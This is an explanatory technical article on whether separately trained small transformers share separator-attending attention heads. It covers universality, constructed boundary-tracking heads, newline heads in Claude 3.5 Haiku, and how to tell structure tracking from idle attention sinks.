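# Shared structure-tracking attention heads in separately trained small transformers

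## What does it mean for two models to have the same attention head?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It contains attention heads, which move information from one place in a sequence to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand, often sort heads by where they attend. A separator-attending head puts most of its attention on tokens that mark a boundary, such as a newline or an end-of-input mark. This name describes only where the head attends and leaves its function open.

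Suppose two small transformers start from different random weights and learn different tasks, and each ends up with a head that attends to separators. Do the models have the same head, or two heads that merely look alike? To answer, we need to define some terms and then decide what counts as the same head.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words in ordinary text and can be single letters in toy tasks. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector. From then on, each position in the sequence carries a running vector, which is the sum of its token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each component of the network reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual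 stream. It has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds to the stream in two stages. First, several attention heads run in parallel. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward block, multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP handles each position separately, so one position can affect another only through attention. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that could come next.

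Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a single head computes. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head scores each position $j$ that it may read, then turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

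$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The second expression is the softmax function, which makes all weights positive and sum to 1. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. Later positions get a weight of exactly zero. The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern, with one row per reading position. Softmax can concentrate most of the attention on one position. If a position can read six positions, and one of them scores 4 while the rest score 0, that one gets about 92% of the attention and the others get under 2% each.

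With the weights in place, the head takes a weighted average and writes it back to the stream:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The head therefore has two halves. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues show how separable the halves are with a thought experiment that runs a model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. The first run needs only the QK circuits, and in a model without MLPs, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens. Because the halves are separable, two heads can have identical attention patterns and still copy entirely different information.

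### Two models, one format

For example, two models with two layers each might read the sequence "BOS a b c SEP" and then write an answer one token at a time. BOS marks the beginning of the input and SEP marks the end, while a, b and c stand for any three letters, drawn anew for each sequence. Model A copies the letters, and model B reverses them. Counting from BOS at position 0, SEP is at position 4, where each model produces its first answer letter.

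| Reading position | Token at that position | Has the separator appeared? | Model A needs | Model B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | SEP | yes | a (from position 1) | c (from position 3) |
| 5 | first answer letter | yes | b (from position 2) | b (from position 2) |
| 6 | second answer letter | yes | c (from position 3) | a (from position 1) |

At every output step, both models need the information that the input has ended and the answer has begun. They also need a letter, but usually a different one. With $n$ letters, model A at position $i$ needs the letter from position $i - n$, and model B needs the one from position $2n + 1 - i$. The two letters match in the middle row only because three is an odd number. Where a position lies in the format is structure, while which letter belongs there is behavioural content, which training taught one model and not the other.

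*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known copying mechanism in which two heads in different layers together continue a repeated sequence. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Once model A has written a, this mechanism copies b, the letter that followed a in the input.

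Model B could use the same previous-token head. After writing c, it could attend back to the c in the input and copy the stored predecessor, b. Two models with opposite behaviours could therefore share this head, although training might well find a different solution for either model, such as one that uses only positions.

### Why head numbers carry no meaning

Researchers refer to heads by an index such as L1H3, meaning layer 1, head 3. The obvious way to look for a shared part is to compare L1H3 in model A with L1H3 in model B. This fails because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write a layer with $h$ heads as

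$$\text{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{Q,i}\,(X W_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads, so swapping the four matrices of head 1 with those of head 3 only changes the order of the sum. The total stays the same, and so does everything later in the network. A model with two layers of four heads each has 24 orderings per layer, or 576 in all, and every one computes the same function.

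Training also doesn't favour a particular head number. The starting weights of all heads in a layer normally come from the same random distribution, so a role that head 3 learned in one run could as easily have been learned by head 1. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes the same point about the standard architecture and allows exceptions only for modified ones. The layer number does matter, because layer 2's input includes layer 1's output, so moving a head between layers will generally change what the model computes.

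A head's raw weights are also ambiguous. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves the attention scores unchanged, and a similar change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a theorem that, barring degenerate weights, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads and differ only in head order and these internal changes. Rotary position encoding, a common scheme that rotates queries and keys by an angle depending on position, permits fewer changes inside the QK circuit, but the heads can still be reordered.

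The theorem would settle whether heads correspond if the two layers computed the same function. Models A and B are supposed to behave differently, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their heads correspond, and we have to test this by experiment. Comparing the weights directly won't work, because rotating a model's whole residual stream changes its weights but not its output. Attention patterns can be compared directly because their rows and columns are token positions, which mean the same thing in both models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compare heads by their patterns for this reason in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*.

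### The universality hypothesis

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) states the universality hypothesis as the claim that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected components that computes something from features. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The weak form holds that common principles exist but that each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

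Chughtai and colleagues' experiments favoured the weak form. They trained small networks to combine elements of finite groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The networks consistently learned one algorithm, which represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them, but runs differed in which matrix representations the network learned, how many, and in what order. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) interprets the wider literature the same way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of individual neurons recur across GPT-2 models with different random starts. This figure may miss some matches, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

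How different two solutions look also depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same data for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned quite disjoint circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines those networks and argues that, under certain conditions on the embeddings, their circuits share one geometry.

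None of this is directly about attention heads, but Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that heads with the same attention patterns appear in different models. They treat this hypothesis as analogous to the universality of features, but not equivalent to it. Bali and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the strong or the weak form holds, because nobody had systematically measured how strong the similarities are.

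For model A alone, strong universality predicts a separator-attending head in every training run. Weak universality predicts only that every run marks the boundary somehow, perhaps with one head or with two heads and an MLP between them. Comparing A with B goes beyond both predictions, because the universality hypothesis covers "similar tasks" without specifying how similar they must be. Copying and reversing share a format and a vocabulary but require different outputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists cases in which networks learned similar representations despite different training sets, objectives or even modalities. These cases are indirect evidence that A and B would share a head, because two networks can learn similar representations using different heads.

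### Five ways in which heads can correspond

Since a head's index can't be used to match it across models, Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. The proposal draws on neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about types of cell although no two brains have identical wiring.

To count as the same, two heads must at least correspond on the functional axis, meaning that they meet the same criteria for what they do, wherever they sit in the network. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests testing this by knocking out each mechanism and seeing whether the two models' behaviour changes in similar ways. In the running example, an experimenter would ablate the candidate head in A and in B, which means removing its output. If both heads mark the boundary, both models should make the same sort of error, perhaps treating answer letters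 as further input. If A can no longer tell where the answer begins but B only scrambles the letters, the two heads do different jobs.

The developmental axis concerns when a mechanism appears during training. To compare two models, one would save copies of each at regular intervals and find the first copy in which some head attends to SEP. If this happened at about the same step in both models, and before either got its letters in the right order, the shared format would be a natural explanation. In Trott's own experiment on previous-token heads, timing was much more consistent than location across models that differed only in random seed.

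Position means the head's layer, either as an absolute number or as a fraction of the network's depth. It is nearly useless for comparing models as shallow as A and B. If two two-layer models have equal numbers of heads per layer, heads picked at random from each will be in the same layer half the time.

The relational axis concerns how a component interacts with others, as an induction head does with a previous-token head. If a separator-attending head in layer 1 fed the letter-fetching head in layer 2 in both models, the relation would be the same even though the fetching heads differ. The previous-token head from the earlier example is a harder case. In A, its output helps determine where the second head attends, while in B it supplies the information that the second head copies. Elhage and colleagues call these K-composition and V-composition, respectively. Whether they count as the same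 relation depends on how strictly one defines the relation.

The last axis, the configurational one, concerns whether the two heads occupy similar regions of weight space. Because of the reorderings and rotations described above, this question makes sense only after the two models have been aligned. Trott knows of no test of this axis for induction heads, the best-studied attention heads.

Two heads can match on one axis and differ on another. For example, a separator-attending head in layer 1 of model A and another in layer 2 of model B would match on function but differ in position if ablating each had the same effect. Function should count most in such a case. It also takes the most work to establish, because an attention pattern does not prove a function without an intervention. Trott makes this caveat about the previous-token measurements.

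### The claim in three parts

The claim under examination joins three statements:

1. The head recurs. Models A and B, trained separately, each contain a separator-attending head, and the two heads correspond.
2. The head tracks structure. Its output carries information about where in the format a position lies, whatever the letters are.
3. The behavioural content lies elsewhere. Other heads or the MLPs make the difference between copying and reversing.

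Each can be false while the others are true. If every training sequence has exactly three letters, SEP is always at position 4, so model B could rely on position alone and never develop the head. Or both models might have the head but use SEP as an attention sink, a token that receives attention but contributes little to the output. The weights in each row have to sum to 1, so the head must attend somewhere even when no token has useful information. Or the head might mark the boundary in both models but also carry part of the reversal rule in model B.

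Direct evidence for the claim has to come from models that were trained separately, behave differently and have matched heads. No single study appears to establish all three. Models that differ only in their seed, several tasks inside one model, and fine-tuned copies of one model provide indirect evidence.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, lessons from small models will transfer to the models people use, and that if it is false, the field should put its effort into automated tools that work on large models directly. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a score for whether two models share an interpretation, which can be computed without knowing the interpretation. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name, the score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language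 models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. They conclude that for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters would be enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. Their score compares representations in models that perform the same task, so it is indirect evidence about heads shared across different tasks.

The other reason is safety. Suppose one model misbehaves and another, trained on the same format, does not. The parts they share are unlikely to be the cause, so the search can start with the rest. How much this narrows the search depends on how much is shared. In a model with two layers of four heads, setting aside one head leaves seven heads and both MLPs, and MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It also depends on the third part of the claim, because if a head that looks shared carries some of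 the unwanted behaviour, the search will have wrongly skipped it.

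## How can attending to a separator track sequence structure?

Attending to a separator is useful only if the head then writes something that later parts of the model can read. What it should write depends on the task. A model may need to represent:

- whether a boundary has passed, which distinguishes answer letters from input letters in the running example
- which segment a position is in, if the sequence has several boundaries
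- how far a position lies past the latest boundary.

A single attention head with hand-picked weights can approximate each of these. This proves only that a solution exists, and training may find a different one or fail to find any.

### Whether a boundary has passed

Take the sequence "BOS a b c SEP" again, and a head in layer 1. Its QK circuit has to give SEP a high score whichever token is reading. The score is the product of a query and a key, so every token must produce the same query. This works if all residual-stream vectors share a common component. A bias term supplies one, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a bias is equivalent to a dimension that always equals one. Let $W_Q$ read only this shared component and let $W_K$ respond only to SEP, scaled so that

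$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if token } j \text{ is SEP} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

While the model reads a, b and c, the causal mask hides SEP. All visible tokens score 0, so the head spreads its attention evenly. At position 4, SEP becomes visible and gets $e^5/(e^5+4) = 148.4/152.4$ of the attention, or 97%. At position 6, with seven visible tokens, it still gets 96%.

The OV circuit maps SEP's vector to a direction $f$ in the residual stream and every other token's vector to zero, so the head's output at position $i$ is $A_{i,\text{SEP}}\, f$. The coefficient of $f$ is 0 before the separator and about 0.96 after it. An MLP neuron with a threshold at 0.5 can turn this coefficient into a binary signal of whether the separator has appeared.

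Both models in the running example could use this signal to tell that the answer has begun. Model B could also use it to distinguish two copies of the same letter. After Model B writes c at position 5, its letter-fetching head in layer 2 must find the other c, at position 3 in the input, where the previous-token head has stored b. Only position 5 carries $f$, so a negative weight on $f$ in the fetching head's $W_K$ keeps the head from attending to that position.

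If the OV circuit mapped SEP to zero as well, the attention pattern would look the same, but SEP would only be an attention sink. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) favours this explanation for much of the SEP attention in BERT, an early language model. SEP could still have an effect by taking attention away from other tokens. *SepSeq* (2026) inserts separators into long lists of numbers given to language models, and reports that they drew more attention than ordinary delimiters did and that less attention then reached the earlier segments.

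### Why the signal fades with length

A lead of 5 is enough only for short sequences. If SEP's score exceeds the others by $\Delta$ and $n$ tokens are visible, its weight is

$$A_{i,\text{SEP}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + (n-1)}$$

Each further token adds 1 to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone.

| Visible tokens | SEP's weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 93% |
|---|---|---|
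| 12 | 148.4 / (148.4 + 11) = 93% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 148.4 / (148.4 + 99) = 60% | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 148.4 / (148.4 + 999) = 13% | 9.5 |

With a lead of 5, SEP's weight falls below one half at about 150 visible tokens. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would then behave as if no separator had appeared. A model trained only on short sequences could fail this way on longer ones.

The lead in score has to grow only with the logarithm of the length, so ten times as many tokens require a lead about 2.3 points larger. Scaling up $W_Q$ increases the lead by widening all score differences. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses the same scaling to suppress tokens that a counting head should ignore.

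### Which segment a position is in

Suppose the sequence has several separators, and BOS gets the same high score as each of them. After $k$ separators, $k+1$ tokens share the top score. If the other tokens get negligible attention, the separators together receive $k/(k+1)$ of the total. If the OV circuit writes $f$ for SEP and nothing for BOS, the amount of $f$ is 0 in the first segment, 1/2 in the second, 2/3 in the third, and so on. A single head can therefore encode the number of separators so far.

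The count depends on BOS. Without it, all the attention would go to the separators, and the head would write the same amount for two separators as for twenty. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, without positional encodings or causal masking, softmax attention preserves the proportions of different tokens but loses their number, so "10" and "1100" produce the same result. Because BOS occurs exactly once, it gives the head a fixed reference for counting separators.

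This counter has two weaknesses. Each additional separator raises the separators' share of attention by less, from 1/6 between one separator and two to less than 1/100 between ten and eleven. Other tokens also dilute that share. With a lead of 5 and 100 visible tokens, three separators receive 65% of the attention, close to the 67% that two would receive in the ideal case, so an MLP tuned on short sequences would output a count of two. The ratio of the separators' weight to BOS's weight remains exactly $k$ at any length, because the other tokens reduce both by the same factor. A head that wrote the two weights in separate directions would therefore preserve the count, but a later MLP would have to approximate a division to read it.

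Theorists have built similar counters. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), the last token attends only to tokens identical to itself. Each of the $c$ matches gets about $1/c$ of the attention, and an MLP inverts this number. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) sets $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, which makes attention uniform. Position $i$ then averages over $i+1$ tokens, and if $k$ of them are separators, the head can write $k/(i+1)$. This head carries information about the segment but attends to separators no more than to other tokens, so a search for separator-attending heads would miss it.

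Training can produce something close to these constructions. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a small transformer, trained without positional encodings, that counts the 1s in delimited regions of a sequence. The 1s attended only to the delimiters before them, and the outputs of that attention layer clustered by region. A later head attended to BOS and to the 1s in the requested region, so the split of its attention between them depended on the number of 1s. This result supports the mechanism, but a single counting task can't show whether the head would recur for another behaviour.

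Sometimes only the latest separator matters, for instance if different separators open different kinds of segment. A recency term in the attention score can make the head attend mostly to that separator. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 for every position closer to the reading token. If two separators are 6 positions apart, the later one scores 3 higher and gets about 20 times as much attention ($e^3 \approx 20$). The OV circuit can then copy information from that separator's vector, such as the type of segment it opens.

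The recency term also favours the ordinary tokens after the separator. With a lead of 5, a separator ten positions back scores no higher than the reading token. In a long sequence with one separator, the separator gets 98% of the weight when it is one position back, but only 28% when it is ten positions back. This is a nuisance if the head is supposed to give a yes or no, but the steady fall can also be used to measure how far back the separator is.

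### How far a position lies past the boundary

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy head that measures distance in this way. By default, the head puts all of its attention on the last newline. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of that attention, so after $j$ tokens the newline has $1-\alpha j$ left. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it has 70% left after six tokens and none after twenty, so the head can't measure distances beyond twenty tokens. The newline adds nothing to the output, while every other token adds an amount proportional to its length in characters, so the head outputs a running character count for the line.

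In the running example, both models could use the distance past SEP to find their next letter. Model A would count that distance forwards from BOS, and model B would count it backwards from SEP. Iteration heads, which step through an input one token at a time, depend on the same kind of distance.

### Newline heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues' toy head simplified what they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, using prose whose newlines they had removed and replaced with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. To do so, it has to combine the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word.

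Several heads in the model's first layer measure the distance from the last newline. One of them, L0H1, attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer does, its output favours about 40, with a correction for long or short tokens. Other heads switch at other distances. Together, the five most important heads in this layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count ($R^2 = 0.93$).

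Line-width heads attend from one newline to the previous newline, which helps measure the length of a complete line. Boundary heads then compare the current character count with that line width. They attend to the newline when the count is slightly below the width, so their attention weight reflects how close the end of the line is. The constructed flag differs because its score for SEP is the same for every reader. A single boundary head is ambiguous, since one of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Several heads with different offsets together resolve the ambiguity.

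Interventions confirmed that the model uses these measurements. The character count lies along a curve that occupies about six dimensions of the residual stream. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the stream that holds the count, predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a newline. When they replaced the count with the average representation of a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether the line would break. These tests don't show how much any single head contributes to the representation.

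The model has also learned that tokens other than newlines can mark boundaries. The string "@@" is a delimiter in git diffs, which record changes to code. When it was inserted into ordinary prose, heads that normally attend from newline to newline attended to it, and the prediction of the line break was disrupted. Most of the 180 two-character strings that Gurnee and colleagues tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mainly resembled code or delimiters.

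It is less clear how far the geometry extends to other models and kinds of structure. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found such curves for quantities that depend locally on which token is present. Quantities that require combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

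### A line-width head with other jobs

Studying a head on one task can give too simple a picture of it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool in *HeadVis* that displays what a head does across ordinary text. They used it to re-examine one of Haiku's line-width heads. The head attended from a newline to the previous one, as expected. It also attended between parts of years, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between parts of long words, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

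To check that these were separate behaviours, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest. They then projected each set onto the few directions in which it varied most. All three sets split into clusters that matched the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues use such projections to generate hypotheses, since a visible cluster may not affect the attention score, but the clusters and token patterns together made them fairly confident that the behaviours were separate. For the year behaviour, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, an odd limit that neither the token patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed.

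A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write unrelated information in different directions for later components to read separately. Two models could therefore share the newline behaviour while their heads differ in everything else they do, which makes it harder to say that the models share a head. Ablating such a head would remove all its functions at once, so a drop in performance would not show that the loss of boundary tracking was responsible. Both Haiku studies examine a single trained model, so they provide no evidence about whether such heads recur across separately trained models.

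### Boundaries in small transformers trained on recursion

In an earlier study, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch. The models had a two-layer encoder that reads the input and a two-layer decoder that writes the output, with two attention heads per layer. The decoder attends to the input through cross-attention and to its own earlier output through self-attention.

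One task was to add 1 to a binary number. With the least significant digit first, eleven is 1101 and twelve is 0011. The rule is to turn the leading 1s into 0s, turn the first 0 into a 1, and copy the rest. The first 1 in the output therefore marks the boundary between rewriting and copying, even though the format has no dedicated separator. A head in the last decoder layer attended to the 1s already written. To test whether the model relied on the first 1 as a boundary, Zhang and colleagues replaced 0s in the rewritten stretch with 1s. In about 93% of cases, the model switched to copying and copied the remaining digits correctly. The intervention changed the token, not the head, so it is more direct evidence that the model uses the 1 as a boundary than that it uses this head to detect it.

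A separate model, trained with the largest digit first, found the boundary by position. It could recover from corrupted digits in its output, but when Zhang and colleagues moved the positional encoding that normally precedes the rewritten stretch to a random place, the model began rewriting there. One of its heads did attend to the digit before the change, and this specialisation emerged gradually as they raised the learning rate. Even for a single arithmetic function, the format affected whether the model used a token or a position to find the boundary.

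The other task was to list the values in a binary tree. Brackets in the input enclose subtrees, and EMPTY tokens stand for missing ones. A pre-order traversal lists each node before its subtrees, so a tree with a at the root, c on the left and t on the right gives a, c, t, the same order as in the input. An in-order traversal lists each node between its left and right subtrees and gives c, a, t. A model can therefore do a full pre-order traversal without the brackets, and the trained model did, with cross-attention only to the node values. The models failed completely on unseen trees in full in-order traversal, where the brackets matter.

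Zhang and colleagues also trained models to perform only a fixed number of traversal steps. In these models, brackets mattered for both in-order and pre-order traversals. In the in-order version, one cross-attention head in the first decoder layer attended to upcoming brackets and EMPTY tokens, while the other attended to the input tokens in order. Both heads in the second layer attended to the value the model had to copy next. In the pre-order version, the important heads attended to brackets when the model had to mark the start of an unprocessed subtree.

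The researchers used activation patching to identify the important heads. They ran a model on one input, ran it again with a single token changed, then restored one head's original activation to see how much of the original output came back. Cross-attention in the decoder was crucial, while individual self-attention heads in the encoder made little difference. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the patching did not recover the full circuit.

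The tree results come close to the comparison of models A and B, because the tree models were also trained separately, had different outputs and attended to boundary tokens. But Zhang and colleagues did not match heads between the models, so the results are not direct evidence that the models share a head. A head can in principle count boundaries through its attention weights, but they found no sign that training on these tasks produced such a head. Instead, the models learned to remove a fixed number of bracket levels, and adding heads let them handle more complex trees.

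## How can we tell structure tracking from idle attention?

An idle head still has to attend to something, because its attention weights must sum to 1. Separators are convenient because they occur in every sequence and always have the same embedding. Models A and B might both contain a head that attends to SEP for this reason alone.

### Why an idle head attends to a fixed token

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a head to attend to BOS. In Ran-Milo's task, each sequence contains BOS, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, a single attention layer has to output the average of all tokens since BOS. It has to output zero everywhere else. As the layer's error approaches zero, its attention to BOS approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

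If the head gave ordinary tokens a noticeable share of its attention at the quiet positions, where its output must be zero, the OV circuit would have to map those tokens to almost zero. The head then couldn't output their average at the trigger. BOS avoids this conflict because it never counts towards the average. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the same task without attending to BOS. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees such a sink only in some layer at some position.

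SEP could act as an attention sink, like BOS, once it has appeared. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can become a local sink.

The same head can be idle on one input and active on another. Ran-Milo cites a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS, and a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. A head that looks idle in the copying task might therefore be active on inputs the experimenter didn't try. Idle attention may even be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that it keeps a model from mixing information between positions too much.

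### What BERT's separator contributes

*What Does BERT Look At?* measured attention in BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments with two SEP tokens each. Evenly spread attention would have given SEP about 1/64 of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 it received more than half. Over 90% of the attention from SEP tokens went to themselves and each other. This is evidence against the explanation that SEP collects information about its segment for other heads to read, because that would require SEP to attend broadly over the segment.

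Other evidence fitted idle attention better. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to SEP. From layer 5 onwards, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weights on SEP was very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly have changed BERT's output.

This is weaker evidence against a boundary flag than against a store of segment content. A flag needs only SEP's identity, so SEP doesn't have to attend to its segment. A flag could also have a tiny gradient. In the constructed head from earlier, the flag's strength is about 0.96 after the separator and the MLP's threshold is 0.5, so small changes in attention have no effect, but removing the flag would. BERT's attention also runs in both directions, so every position can attend to both separators, and attending to one is poor evidence that it came earlier in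 the text.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much SEP adds to a head's output. A token's contribution has length $A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, where $A_{ij}$ is the token's attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is its vector after the OV circuit transforms it. If SEP has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. A letter with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much.

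BERT behaved much like this example. SEP generally contributed little despite its large weights, and its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also produced shorter vectors for frequent words, so part of the effect may have little to do with separators. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found unusually short value vectors for the first token in models that generate text from left to right.

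For this reason, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) evaluates heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights. But a vector's length doesn't determine its effect. A vector of length 0.1 can have a large effect if a later neuron multiplies it by 10, and a long vector has no effect if no later component uses it.

### The same pattern from two mechanisms

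*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates two mechanisms that produce the same attention pattern. In a no-op, the sink's transformed vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, that vector is substantial, and the head adds it at many positions. The constructed boundary flag is a broadcast from SEP.

They also derived a limit on how long a no-op sink's vector can be. Suppose a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, and no token's transformed vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's vector $v_s$ satisfies

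$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

At position 6 of the running example, SEP gets 96% of the attention, so $\epsilon = 0.04$. With $V_{\max} = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, SEP's vector can be no longer than $0.13/0.96$, or about 0.14.

Both mechanisms occurred in pretrained vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. When Fesser and colleagues set the value vector of a no-op sink to zero, little changed, but removing the head's attention to the sink was much more disruptive. For broadcast sinks, both interventions had substantial effects. Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with one from another image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary token's vector, so the broadcast was largely the same for every image.

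A boundary flag should likewise be the same whatever the letters are. It also has to differ before and after the boundary, because a constant signal from BOS at every position would carry no information about where SEP is.

Attention that acts as a no-op can still reflect structure. Suppose a head moves information between the input letters but stops once SEP appears, because SEP has a high attention score and a zero value vector. Its attention to SEP adds nothing, yet the head behaves differently before and after SEP. Classifying heads by value norm alone would group this head with one that is idle throughout.

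### Heads with the right pattern and the wrong role

Even a head that attends to an informative token may be irrelevant to the task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in three language models with about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The tasks were:

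- naming the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives the other an object
- completing a range of years with a later year
- continuing an ordered sequence, such as the days of the week
- recalling which city a person lives in, when the prompt mentions two people and two cities.

For each task, Xu scored heads by how strongly the final position attended to a relevant token compared with other tokens, and usually selected the top five. Xu also tested previous-token heads, which had at least 100 times the baseline attention to their targets, and induction heads, which had at least 50 times. Xu ablated the selected heads by replacing their outputs with their average over a batch. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows the main result for each model as a change in accuracy, in percentage points.

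| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | previous-token heads: −82 | heads attending to the giver: −32 | heads attending to the recipient: −18 |
| Give a later year | heads attending to the start year: −69 | no group changed accuracy by more than 1 | previous-token heads: −6 |
| Continue the sequence | heads selected for attending to the current item: −38 | heads selected for attending to the current item: −81 | previous-token heads: −58 |
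| Recall the city | heads attending to the city: +37 | previous-token heads: −32 | previous-token heads: −38 |

No task had the same main group in all three models, although previous-token heads had similar effects on the city task in OLMo and OLMoE. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attended to the recipient raised accuracy at naming the recipient by 7 points. Xu sorts such results into five outcomes: a primary cause, a secondary cause, a correlate with the right pattern but no causal role, an interferer whose removal helps, or a null result.

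The city task shows how attention sinks can distort this method's results. Ablating Pythia's five selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token, and each of the five interfered with the task on its own. When Xu excluded first-token heads and selected five others, ablation lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where all five selected heads attended mainly to the first token but three supported the task. Excluding first-token heads left a group with almost no effect.

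Xu classes a head as a first-token head if the first token gets at least 30 times the baseline attention and no other standard pattern fits better. In the paper's table, such heads make up 43% of heads in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 54–78% in the three larger models, although the text gives the whole 43–78% range as applying to 1B-class models. Idle attention is therefore a serious possibility for any head that attends to a special token, but the OLMo result shows that a head with the first-token label isn't necessarily idle.

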